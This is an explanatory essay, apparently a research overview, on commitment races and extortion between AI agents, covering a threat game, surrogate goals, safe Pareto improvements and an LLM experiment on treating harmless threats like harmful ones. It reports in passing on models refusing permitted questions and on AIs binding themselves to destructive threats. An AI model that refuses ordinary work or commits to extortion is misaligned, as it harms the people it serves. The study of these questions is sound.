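These two rules for fair division can give very different results. Suppose there are 100 units of water. The defender's people can use all of it, but the rival has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, which gives them 50 units each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, so the defender gets about 67 units and the rival 33. If the defender insists on 67 and the rival on 50, each will see the other's demand as bullying.

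The numbers in the running example show why a defender might commit without looking. Suppose it can install its refusal program now, or first check whether the rival has committed. Let *p* be the probability that the rival already has, and *r* the probability that a rival that hasn't will do so during the check. Installing the program now loses 10,000*p* on average. Checking first loses 1,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*)*r*, because the defender concedes if it finds a commitment. It should therefore skip the check if

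9*p* < (1 − *p*)*r*.

If the rival is certain to use the delay to commit, the defender should skip the check whenever *p* is below 10%. If *r* is only 20%, *p* has to be below about 2%.

The rival also has reason to commit without looking, as long as its credence that the defender will refuse is below two thirds. If its credence is 30%, it expects to gain 550 by committing. The defender thinks there is a 5% chance that the rival has already committed, and is sure that the rival would commit during a check. It therefore expects to lose 500 by committing now and 1,000 by waiting. Both sides can reasonably commit given these beliefs, but if both do, the rival destroys the 10,000.

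*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) finds that even with conditional programs, players can still end up in conflict if each is confident enough that the other will play favourably. A player could write a program that demands its favourite outcome unless the opponent always demands the opposite, but such an opponent can then exploit it.

Kokotajlo argues that even a capable AI may fail to see the danger and choose a better commitment, because the pressure to commit early may act on it before it is wise enough. He also considers the objection that brutal threats and costly fights are rare among people today. He replies that an AI can bind itself just by altering its code, and that it may be harder to retaliate against and less concerned about its reputation. People also do sometimes fight, especially where there is no government. Still, he says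 he holds his claims weakly and isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

### Two demands for 60%

In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example of incompatible commitments. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both could lock in the demand before either sees that the other has.

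The length of this delay matters in the threat game. Suppose the rival and the defender each plan to commit at a random time during the day, but give way if they see the other's commitment before then. If verification takes an hour, there is about an 8% chance that both commit without seeing the other's commitment. The defender's average loss across all outcomes is then about 1,275, which is worse than always paying. If verification takes a minute, the chance falls to about 0.14% and the average loss to 513.

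A race makes collisions more likely because both sides hurry. If both commit at random times within the first two hours, and verifying a commitment takes an hour, there is a 75% chance that neither sees the other's commitment before making its own. Cutting the delay to one minute lowers the chance to 1.7%, so fast verification is valuable.

Errors in what each side sees can also lead to conflict. In *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, Wolitzky (2022) studies a player who claims resources and another who sees the claim imperfectly before accepting or contesting it. The players sometimes end up in conflict even though they know each other's preferences, and noisier observation makes this more likely.

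Each AI could instead demand 60% unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that this would always solve the problem. Each AI might prefer an unconditional demand because it expects the other to exploit its flexibility by demanding more. In the threat game, too, each side would like the other to be flexible.

*Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) offers a more hopeful result. Two players bargain repeatedly, and each agreement becomes the status quo for the next negotiation. If they commit to incompatible demands, they lose what they could have shared that period. When the players are patient and committing lowers their payoffs only slightly, there are equilibria in which they commit to fair demands almost all the time. But these players can recover from a conflict in the next period, whereas the people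 the defender protects may not survive the first one.

### Refusing on principle

Some decision theorists think that only agents with a flawed way of making decisions would get caught in a commitment race. On this view, a rational defender ignores threats made only because they might work, even when it is already facing one, because a rival that expected to be ignored would have had no reason to make the threat.

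An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its action would cause from now on. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, it gives in to a threat that is credible enough. Other theories also consider that the rival may have predicted the defender's decision. An agent that follows updateless decision theory, for example, uses the policy that looked best before it learned what situation it was in, so it might ignore evidence that a threat is credible.

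Suppose a rival correctly predicts the defender's response with probability *x*, and threatens only when it expects a concession. On average, the defender loses 10,000(1 − *x*) by refusing and 1,000*x* by conceding. Refusing is better if *x* is above 10/11, or about 91%. At 95%, the defender loses 500 by refusing and 950 by conceding. But if the rival threatens regardless of its prediction, the defender loses less by conceding, whichever decision theory the defender uses.

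A less drastic policy is to concede just rarely enough that making the threat leaves the rival worse off on average. Suppose one player proposes how to split $10, and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. If $5 each is fair and the proposer offers only $4, keeping $6, the other player can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then averages slightly less than the $5 it would have got from a fair offer.

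In the threat game, the rival's fair payoff is 0, so the defender can concede slightly less than a third of the time. Conceding this often reduces the defender's average loss from 10,000 to about 7,000 against a rival that threatens anyway. If the rival lost 5,000 instead of 500 by carrying out the threat, the defender could concede almost five times in six, and its average loss would be about 2,500.

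*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* objects that all this assumes the other side will adapt to the defender's policy. The defender refuses to adapt to the rival's policy because it doesn't want to be exploited, and the rival may reason the same way. Two updateless agents that ignore each other's demands are back in a simultaneous game of Chicken. Each has a reason to drive straight if it expects the other to swerve, and they may start with different expectations.

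Ignoring refusals can be sensible for a rival. Suppose it commits to threatening every defender it meets, and 40% of them refuse. With each refusal, the rival loses 500 and the defender loses 10,000, but the rival still gains 400 per defender on average. The policy produces an average loss for the rival only when more than two thirds of defenders refuse.

The rival would do better in the short run if it read each defender's code and spared those that refuse. It would then gain 600 per defender. But once other defenders noticed that refusing kept them safe, they would refuse too, and the rival would gain nothing. If it threatens everyone instead, defenders that adapt to its policy will concede. The better policy therefore depends on how many defenders adapt and how many refuse on principle.

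*Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that a rival may refrain from extortion if it thinks its decision is correlated with those of others who might extort it. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* predicts that smart agents will mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, since more agents will accept fair demands than aggressive ones. But it argues that no one can rely on all capable AIs reasoning alike. Even two AIs that accept the same decision theory might model their situation differently.

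### Being easier to read

It is unclear who benefits when both sides can read each other's code. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reports an argument that when only one side can read the other, the side being read has the advantage. Its example is an AI that can predict people perfectly but is opaque to them. The people can make commitments that the AI will recognise, but they can't check any commitment the AI makes.

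In the threat game, if only the rival can read the other's source code, the defender can deter it by disclosing that it will refuse to concede. The rival could try to commit first, but a defender that doesn't know this has no reason to concede. If only the defender can read the other's code, the rival commits and the defender concedes. A defender should therefore want its code to be easy to read, and might do better if it can't read the rival's. Wolitzky similarly finds that when both sides make claims, a player is better off if the other sees its claims more precisely.

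This advantage disappears if the rival commits before it reads. An opaque rival can also show it is serious in other ways, such as carrying out part of the threat. If it destroys 1,000 of the 10,000 at once, the defender may believe the rest of the threat without seeing any code.

### Making commitments wait

The Boomerang protocol would give agents time to notice that their commitments clash. They register their commitments in one place, such as a blockchain or an international body, which records the time of each. There are three main rules:

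- A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, and its maker can withdraw it until then.
- Before the delay ends, the maker submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, and it opens the decision afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, so the maker can't safely use it to put pressure on the other side.
- An agent may make its decision depend on what happens to an earlier commitment, but not on what happens to a later one.

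Suppose the delay is one minute. The rival registers a threat one second after noon, and the defender registers a refusal a second later without having seen the threat. Normally the rival would then destroy the 10,000. Under Boomerang, the defender has most of a minute to notice the clash. Because it registered second, it can withdraw its refusal if the rival keeps the threat. The rival keeps it, so the defender withdraws and loses 1,000 instead of 10,000. If the defender had registered first, the rival could have withdrawn its threat in the same way, and there would have been peace.

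The delay prevents an accidental disaster but still rewards the first to register. It also doesn't force the second party to back down, so a defender that refuses on principle would still refuse. If the rival also kept its threat, the delay would achieve nothing. Another rule lets the first party respond to a later offer, so both can replace a hasty outcome with a better one. That wouldn't help the defender here, because no outcome is better for both sides than a payment of 1,000.

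Boomerang works only if binding commitments are much harder to make elsewhere. A rival that can bind itself privately has little reason to accept the delay. Even within the system, a rival could announce its decision publicly and pay a reliable proxy to seal and submit it, which would make the announcement credible before the delay ended.

### Committing before looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that an AI can take its time choosing a commitment as long as it doesn't simulate the other AI first. The other AI's commitments can't influence it until it runs that simulation. The two may still make overlapping demands, so the post proposes penalties that start small.

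In one example, two AIs each commit to taking 51% of a pie. Each initially takes half, then destroys whatever the other has above 49%, plus another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each loss increases the penalty that the loser imposes on the other, until both are left with 47%. The second penalty discourages excessive demands. Without it, an AI would lose nothing by demanding 70% in the hope of meeting one that asked for only 30%.

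If both demand *d* percent of the pie under this rule, where *d* is between 50 and about 67, each gets 200 − 3*d* percent. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, both demand 60%, so each would get 20% and they would destroy the other 60%. Small misjudgements destroy little of the pie under this method, but it relies on the AIs predicting each other's demands fairly well. According to the post, superintelligent AIs should be able to do this.

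The method fits the threat game poorly. The rival's button destroys everything at once, and a rival that wants a frightening threat has no reason to replace it with a milder one. The post is also about AIs so far apart that they influence each other only through simulation. A nearby rival can send the defender a message about its threat instead.

Within days of publication, the post's author found a flaw that might be fatal. An AI could make an exception and give in to any opponent that bound itself before it could have known about the exception. This seems harmless because the exception can't have encouraged those opponents to bind themselves. A defender with this exception would lose 1,000 to such a rival instead of 10,000. But if many defenders make the exception, rivals that commit early without reading the defender's code will do well, and the race to commit first will resume. A rival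 that suspects the exception exists also has a reason not to read the code.

### Trying to agree first

Two programs could start by looking for a joint policy that both consider good, and make their own demands only if they don't find one. In the threat game, they might agree that the rival makes no threat and the defender keeps its money. Each program's fallback does as well as possible for its own side while limiting what the other side can get. The limit is slightly below what the other side would get under the joint policy the program considers best, so the other side has a reason to agree to that policy.

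Learning about the other side's commitments is less risky for a program like this, because it won't simply give in to them. But the two sides need compatible ideas of a good policy. Suppose the defender thinks it should pay nothing, and the rival thinks the defender should pay 300. The defender's fallback concedes to 30% of threats, so the rival loses 50 per threat on average. The rival's fallback makes a threat with probability 31%, so even a defender that always concedes loses 310 on average.

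If both programs use their fallbacks, the rival has a 22% chance of destroying the 10,000. The defender loses about 2,260 on average and the rival about 16. Both would have done better under either side's preferred policy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about decision theory and AI, proposed a way to reduce the losses from disagreements about fairness. Each side offers a series of outcomes, each worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side than the one before, until the two series meet. Neither side gains by starting with a more selfish idea of fairness.

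*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that one side may not want to take part. In its example, a misaligned AI is confident that a friendly AI would otherwise back down, and might worry that the friendly AI will demand more once it knows that they will avoid the worst conflict. The friendly AI could promise not to, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if the other had stayed out, which may be harder to verify than an ordinary commitment.

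### Threat-resistant bargaining

Bargaining theorists have proposed many rules for what two parties should settle for, and some reward threats. One is the CoCo value, which *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* discusses. It bases each side's share on an imagined contest in which both try to maximise their own payoff minus the other's. A side that can do a lot of damage while losing little itself does well in this contest and gets a larger share.

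The ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction", uses a different contest. One side moves first, and the other does whatever is best for itself in response. The first side can pay the other just enough to do what maximises their total payoff instead, and keeps the rest of the gain. For the rival, the most it can extract in this way is

*S*ᵣ = maxₐ [max_b (*u*ᵣ(*a*, *b*) + *u*_d(*a*, *b*)) − max_b *u*_d(*a*, *b*)],

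where *a* is the rival's action, *b* is the defender's, and *u*ᵣ and *u*_d are their payoffs. The defender's *S*_d is the same with the roles exchanged. If *M* is the largest total payoff available, the rival's ROSE value is ½*M* + ½(*S*ᵣ − *S*_d), and the defender's is ½*M* + ½(*S*_d − *S*ᵣ).

Suppose first that the rival can only press its button or leave it alone, and the defender can only offer payments. The largest total payoff is 0. Pressing the button would reduce the rival's payoff by 500 and the defender's by 10,000, so the rival would win the CoCo contest by 9,500. The CoCo value gives the rival half of that, so the defender pays 4,750. Under the ROSE value, the rival can't extract anything by pressing the button, because that reduces the total payoff by more than it reduces the defender's. Both *S*ᵣ and *S*_d are 0, so the defender pays nothing. This would still be true if the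 button destroyed 100,000.

The result changes if the rival can bind itself to press the button only after a refusal. The total payoff is still 0 if the defender concedes, but the defender can no longer do better than −1,000 by itself, so *S*ᵣ is 1,000. If the defender moves first, it can refuse and there is no threat, so *S*_d is still 0. The ROSE value gives the rival 500 and the defender −500, halfway between extortion and peace. Making the threat more destructive doesn't increase this payment, but a demand for 5,000 would raise it to 2,500. The inventor of the ROSE value later reported a different rule that provably avoids the problem with conditional threats, though it still needed a lot of work.

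Both sides also have to accept the rule. A rival that expects to get 1,000 by committing first has no reason to settle for 500 or nothing. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that agents generally have an interest in making threats less effective as long as they don't know whether they will make or receive them. A rival confident that it will only make threats may not share that interest.

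## Limiting the harm if a threat is carried out anyway

A rival may carry out its threat even if the defender disclosed its refusal early enough and proved it. The rival may have committed itself earlier, or it may value a reputation for ruthlessness at more than the 500 it loses. The people the defender protects then lose the 10,000 that a payment of 1,000 would have saved.

If the rival would always threaten a defender that pays, disclosing a refusal is worthwhile only if it keeps the chance of a binding threat below 10%. The limit is stricter if the rival would threaten a paying defender less often. If it would do so only 30% of the time, for example, paying loses 300 on average, so the chance of a binding threat must be below 3%.

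These averages add up losses that fall on different people. Suppose the company that runs the defender would have paid the 1,000, and the 10,000 stands for the homes and lives of a valley's residents. If disclosure lowers the chance of a binding threat to 4%, the company saves its 1,000 and the residents face a 4% risk of losing everything, under a policy they didn't write and without sharing in the savings. They might still want the policy, for example if the rival would spend the 1,000 on threatening them again, but the company can't infer their consent from a low average loss. The company would have a much better case if the residents lost little or nothing when the policy failed.

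### Moving the threat to a harmless target

A surrogate goal is an added goal that draws threats away from what someone really cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a blog post a year later. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of Alice, who fears that Bob will threaten to kill her unless she gives him money. She changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob now threatens to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and she is not killed.

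In the running example, the rival loses 500 by pressing the button. The defender could adopt the goal of preventing the rival from burning 500 of its own money, and treat the burning as just as bad as losing the 10,000. The rival then gets 1,000 if the defender concedes and loses 500 if the defender refuses, whichever threat it makes. But if the rival burns the money, the people in the valley lose nothing.

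A defender that concedes to slightly less than a third of threats loses about 7,000 on average to a rival that threatens anyway, but about 330 if that rival threatens to burn money instead.

A rival that finds the surrogate threat and the real threat equally attractive might still choose the real one. To prevent this, the defender can make the surrogate threat slightly easier for the rival to make, or give in slightly less often to threats against people. The second option is risky if the rival hasn't understood the surrogate goal, because the rival will then threaten people and the defender will refuse more often than before.

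The choice of surrogate goal matters too. Platinum spheres of that size don't occur naturally, so Alice doesn't have to spend her time preventing them. A goal of preventing murder would be useless, because Bob could violate both it and her original goal with the same act. Baumann also suggests that the surrogate loss should grow with the size of the sphere. A threatener who wants a more frightening threat can then threaten to make a bigger sphere, and has less reason to add a death threat.

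Surrogate goals are harder to design when several defenders protect the same people. Suppose three defenders each have a different surrogate goal. The rival can pressure all three by threatening the people, and would lose 500 if it carried out that threat. It could instead make three surrogate threats, but would lose 1,500 if it carried them out, so it will probably threaten the people. The defenders would therefore need to agree on one shared surrogate goal, even though the choice is arbitrary.

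### Getting the rival to believe it

The rival has to believe that the defender has the surrogate goal, just as it has to believe a refusal. If it suspects that the defender doesn't really mind burnt money, it will threaten the people instead. The defender still cares about them, so the result is the same as having no surrogate goal.

Once Alice has the new goal, she has a reason to delete it, and also to hide it, because anyone who knows about it can use it against her. Baumann therefore recommends announcing the change before making it, and committing not to change again. An AI that does this needs the same evidence as one that refuses threats, showing which code is running and whether anyone can replace it.

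The rival can't learn much about a surrogate goal by watching the defender. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that an agent that often acts to avoid death plainly wants to survive, whereas a good surrogate goal doesn't affect behaviour until someone makes a threat. The defender could make the goal believable by spending resources on it, but that is the waste it was trying to avoid. Baumann prefers building AI systems whose goals are transparent to everyone, so disclosed code could be as useful for surrogate goals as for refusals.

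Private information causes a further problem. Suppose the defender thinks that pressing the button would cost the rival 500, but the rival knows that it would cost only 300. Burning 500 is then the more expensive threat, so the rival goes back to threatening the people. The defender could accept a surrogate threat that costs the rival only 300, but this makes the rival harder to deter. For a demand of 1,000, the rival would have to be 77% confident that the defender will refuse, rather than the 67% that is enough when the threat costs 500.

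*Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models this effect as a bargaining problem. Let *T* be the target's loss if the threatener carries out the threat, *C* the threatener's own loss, and α the threat's credibility, between 0 and 1. The Nash solution is the payment *R* that maximises

(α*T* − *R*)(α*C* + *R*),

which gives *R* = α(*T* − *C*)/2. Each 100 that the defender takes off the rival's cost therefore raises the payment by up to 50.

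### A test with language models

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, by Caspar Oesterheld and four colleagues, tested whether language models can treat a harmless threat exactly like a harmful one. The surrogate goal was to prevent threateners from burning their own money. GPT-4 drafted 101 scenarios, which the researchers corrected by hand. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In one version, the company threatens to spend money spreading rumours about the restaurant, and in another it threatens to burn the same amount. A third version of each scenario contained a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

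The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all from 2024 or earlier and far behind today's. In early trials, some of them never gave in to threats. A model that never gives in already treats both kinds of threat alike, so the researchers rewrote the prompt until the answers varied. They report the rates as histograms across scenarios, with 20 answers per scenario, rather than as a single figure for each model. Even strong models gave in to pointless threats, which the target has no reason to fear, about as often as to real ones until the prompt told them not to. The researchers suspect this is because people in the training data rarely make pointless threats.

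They compared four methods:

- A simple prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trains GPT-3.5 to answer surrogate threats as it answers ordinary ones.
- A three-step method uses separate conversations. The model first decides whether the message contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites it as the corresponding ordinary threat, and finally responds to the rewritten version.
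- The fourth method is the same, but with a model fine-tuned for the rewriting step.

For each scenario, the researchers compared the probability of giving in to the surrogate threat with the original model's probability of giving in to the ordinary one. Fine-tuning gave the closest match, the three-step method was nearly as good, and the simple prompt was much worse. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats essentially unchanged, while the simple prompt altered them. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method produced results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. GPT-3.5 learned better from its own earlier answers than from GPT-4's.

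The researchers also looked for side effects in 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody had made a threat. An agent with this surrogate goal might, for instance, start campaigning against artists who burn banknotes.

| Method | Approximate change in behaviour when there was no threat |
|---|---|
| Three-step method | 1–5% |
| Simple prompt, with step-by-step reasoning | Just over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | 9% |
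| Simple prompt, without step-by-step reasoning | More than 10% |

Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on scores in tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on these tests, mostly because the model refused more questions, but didn't hurt GPT-4's scores. The prompt also lowered a few models' scores on a test of truthfulness, and made GPT-4 refuse far more often when asked whether it agreed with various statements.

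The three-step method suits a defender that wants to disclose its procedure. A rival's main worry would be that the model recognises a harmless threat and refuses because nothing is at stake. In the last step, the model receives only the rewritten threat, so it can't tell whether the original was harmless. The rival then has to check only that the first two steps work.

The models in the experiment could only give in or refuse. A real defender threatened with a flood might also reinforce its dam, but it isn't clear what the equivalent would be for a threat to burn money. The experiment also didn't include a threatener that could choose its target, so whether a rival would switch to the harmless threat remains untested.

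### Programs that renegotiate

Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. It is called *safe* because it doesn't depend on predicting how the agents would have bargained. The agents also don't have to agree on what is fair.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé build such improvements into programs that can read each other. Each player keeps the program it would have submitted anyway, called its default, and wraps it in a routine like this:

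```
if the other program also renegotiates:
    work out what the two default programs would do
    if both routines name the same improvement on that, do my part in it
    otherwise, do what my default would do against the other default
otherwise, run my default program
```

Suppose that by default the rival always threatens and the defender always refuses. The rival then gets −500 and the defender gets −10,000. If both routines replace this outcome with "the rival burns 500", the rival still gets −500, but the defender gets 0.

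DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove that each player does at least as well with a renegotiating program as without one, provided the player is certain that the others won't punish renegotiation, for example with tougher demands. This means that when the programs don't reach an agreement, the others' programs must respond to the renegotiating program just as they would have responded to its default.

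The two sides may still want different improvements. The defender wants the rival to back down for nothing, while the rival wants to settle for 600. If their routines specify different outcomes, the rival destroys the 10,000 after all. A second version of the program therefore specifies a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program's set. If the sets overlap, a rule that both players use picks an outcome from the overlap.

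With this version, and similar assumptions about beliefs, the paper proves that no player has to end up with less than the lowest payoff it could get from an efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no change could help one side without hurting the other. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* describes this as guaranteeing each player its least preferred trade.

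In the threat game, the efficient outcomes range from peace to a full concession. The rival gets at least 0 and the defender at least −1,000 across this range, so a clash would end with at least those payoffs instead of −500 and −10,000. At exactly those payoffs, the defender gives up 1,000 but the rival doesn't receive it, for example because the defender destroys the money. The defender can safely offer this because the rival gets no more than it would by backing down.

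A failed refusal would then lose the defender at most 1,000, the same as paying, so the 10% limit would no longer apply. But the rival would also stop losing 500 when the defender refuses, and that loss deters it from making threats. Suppose the rival is 90% sure of a refusal. Without renegotiation, it loses 350 on average by making a threat, so it makes none. With renegotiation, it gains 100 on average, so it makes the threat, and a defender that really does refuse loses 1,000 instead of nothing.

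| How a refused threat ends | Rival | Defender | Credence in a refusal that deters a demand for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival destroys the 10,000 | −500 | −10,000 | 67% |
| The rival burns 500 | −500 | 0 | 67% |
| The rival burns 400 | −400 | 0 | 71% |
| The defender destroys 1,000 of its own money | 0 | −1,000 | 100% |

A defender that relies on deterrence should therefore offer only outcomes that leave the rival with most of its original loss.

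### Open questions about renegotiation

The Center on Long-Term Risk recognises in its research agenda that agents may demand more from the start if they expect less harm when bargaining fails, as people with insurance may take more risks. Others will then agree to a safe Pareto improvement only if agreeing doesn't encourage higher demands, and the agenda includes two candidate tests for this. Under *participation independence*, an agent demands the same whether or not the other side takes part. Under *foreknowledge independence*, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't take part. An agent that demands 60% from everyone passes the first test, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% without the prospect of reduced harm.

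A defender could fail in the same way if it refuses every rival, whether or not the rival renegotiates, but adopted this policy only because it expected failed refusals to be harmless. Researchers don't yet know which of the two tests other agents would insist on.

The theorems also assume that each side can verify how the other's program would have behaved against different programs. Otherwise, the defender can't tell whether the rival would have demanded 1,000 anyway or raised its demand because it saw that the defender renegotiates. The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to find out whether surrogate goals avoid this requirement, since the other side might only need to check that the defender has the goal.

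The assumption that nobody punishes renegotiation is also open to doubt. A rival might be tougher on every program that renegotiates, without studying the defender's program closely. The fallback in the second version of the program is also flawed, because any program of the same general type can claim it, however aggressively that program bargains. A rival therefore has little to lose by pushing harder. The agenda suggests making the offer conditional on the rival's behaviour, but this still has to be shown to work.

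Finally, the theorems assume that both sides commit independently. In unpublished work, the centre's researchers found that the core argument doesn't seem to depend on this assumption. They still want to check what happens when one side moves first, which matters for a defender whose policy is public long before the rival decides.

### Commitments that outsiders can check afterwards

Surrogate goals and renegotiation both require closely examining how the other side decides. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that are easier to enforce because anyone watching the game can see whether the players kept them.

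In the paper's main example, two countries dispute part of a seaway that melting ice has opened up. Each can send its navy or merely announce a claim. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 2, and if both do, they fight a costly war. Instead of acting, each country writes down its choice, and both commit in advance to an outcome for each pair of choices. If one country writes "navy" and the other writes "announce", a lottery gives one of them the whole seaway, including the other's established territory. The seaway is worth more in total under one country's control than divided, so the odds can be set to give the country that wrote "navy" 5 on average and the other 2. If both write the same choice, both do better than if they had acted on it.

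The game on paper is isomorphic to the original, meaning it is the same game with new labels and each player's payoffs rescaled. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) sets out the two assumptions behind this kind of argument. The first is that players treat isomorphic games alike, and the second is that removing an action that is always worse than another doesn't change how they play. Under these assumptions, the countries would do on paper whatever they would have done at sea, and neither would be worse off.

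*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) measures how often such improvements exist in random two-player games, using 50,000 games for each size from three to nine actions per player. Games on paper worked much better when the players could also pay each other. They then produced improvements more often than earlier methods, and the gains were larger. However, payments tended to make it harder for players to agree on which improvement to choose.

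Their theorem about payments rules out any improvement of this kind in the threat game. Peace and a successful threat both have a total payoff of 0, the highest possible, so neither outcome can get better for one side without getting worse for the other. The rescaling therefore has to leave the rival's payoffs of 0 and 1,000 and the defender's payoffs of 0 and −1,000 unchanged. A rescaling of the form *mv* + *b* that leaves two different values of a player's payoffs unchanged leaves all of that player's payoffs unchanged, so a clash still ends with −500 and −10,000.

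If 100 of the 1,000 were lost before reaching the rival, an improvement would exist, but it could not reduce the defender's loss from a clash below 9,000. Random payoffs almost never make two totals exactly equal, so the experiments are a poor guide to extortion.

An outside bettor could make the scheme work. The rival and the defender would first sell a security, then play the threat game on paper. The security would pay its holder 10,500 if the papers read "threaten" and "refuse". In that case the rival would leave the people alone and pay 500 of this sum, and the defender would pay the other 10,000. A buyer who thought this outcome had a 5% chance of happening might offer up to 525 for the security, which the two sides would share. The people would be safe, but the defender would need to have 10,000. Both sides would also have to avoid making any other commitment before the sale, because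 a commitment that made a clash more likely would push up the price. A defender that has already disclosed a fixed refusal doesn't meet this condition.

In their 2025 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider players that can credibly reveal what they would have done and jointly commit to something better. An improvement then exists whenever a wasteful outcome remains after the players rule out irrational actions. The threat game has such an outcome, so this approach would work there. But an AI again has to disclose its program to credibly reveal what it would have done.

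### Adding these measures to a refusal

A defender that plans to use both a surrogate goal and a disclosed refusal should adopt the surrogate goal first. Baumann warns that threateners may punish agents for committing never to give in, to discourage others from doing the same. If the surrogate goal is already in place, threateners can direct that punishment at it. They don't have the same reason to punish the adoption of a surrogate goal because, as Oesterheld and colleagues point out, it doesn't harm them, whereas a commitment never to give in does.

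The order in which the defender adopts the surrogate goal and writes its refusal policy also affects how firmly it refuses. If it writes the policy first, knowing that later threats will only burn money, it has no reason to concede, even to a rival that always threatens. A rival that notices this will ignore the surrogate goal and threaten the people. A defender that already has the surrogate goal treats burning 500 as a loss of 10,000, so it weighs a refusal as carefully as it would have before adopting the goal. The 10% limit still applies to its decision, although the people no longer bear the loss.

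Refusing both kinds of threat may not protect the people. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 10% chance that the defender's operators will override the program and pay to save lives. Nobody would override it to stop the rival burning banknotes. A rival determined to make some threat will therefore threaten the people, and if its estimate is right, the defender loses 9,100 on average.

The defender's program would have to concede to surrogate threats slightly more than 10% of the time to divert that threat to the surrogate goal. The average loss would then be little more than 100. The rival would still lose about 350 on average by making either threat, so the policy would still deter rivals that care only about these payoffs. A rival that wants to look ruthless is harder to divert, because burning its own money would frighten others less than flooding a valley.

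A defender can also rule out these measures by making its refusal too rigid. If its program contains only `return refuse` and nobody can change it, the defender can't later add concessions to surrogate threats or a renegotiation routine. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a similar example of developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could have allowed an exception for surrogate goals when no human can be reached. A defender's developers would likewise have to write the exception into the program before making it unchangeable and disclosing it.
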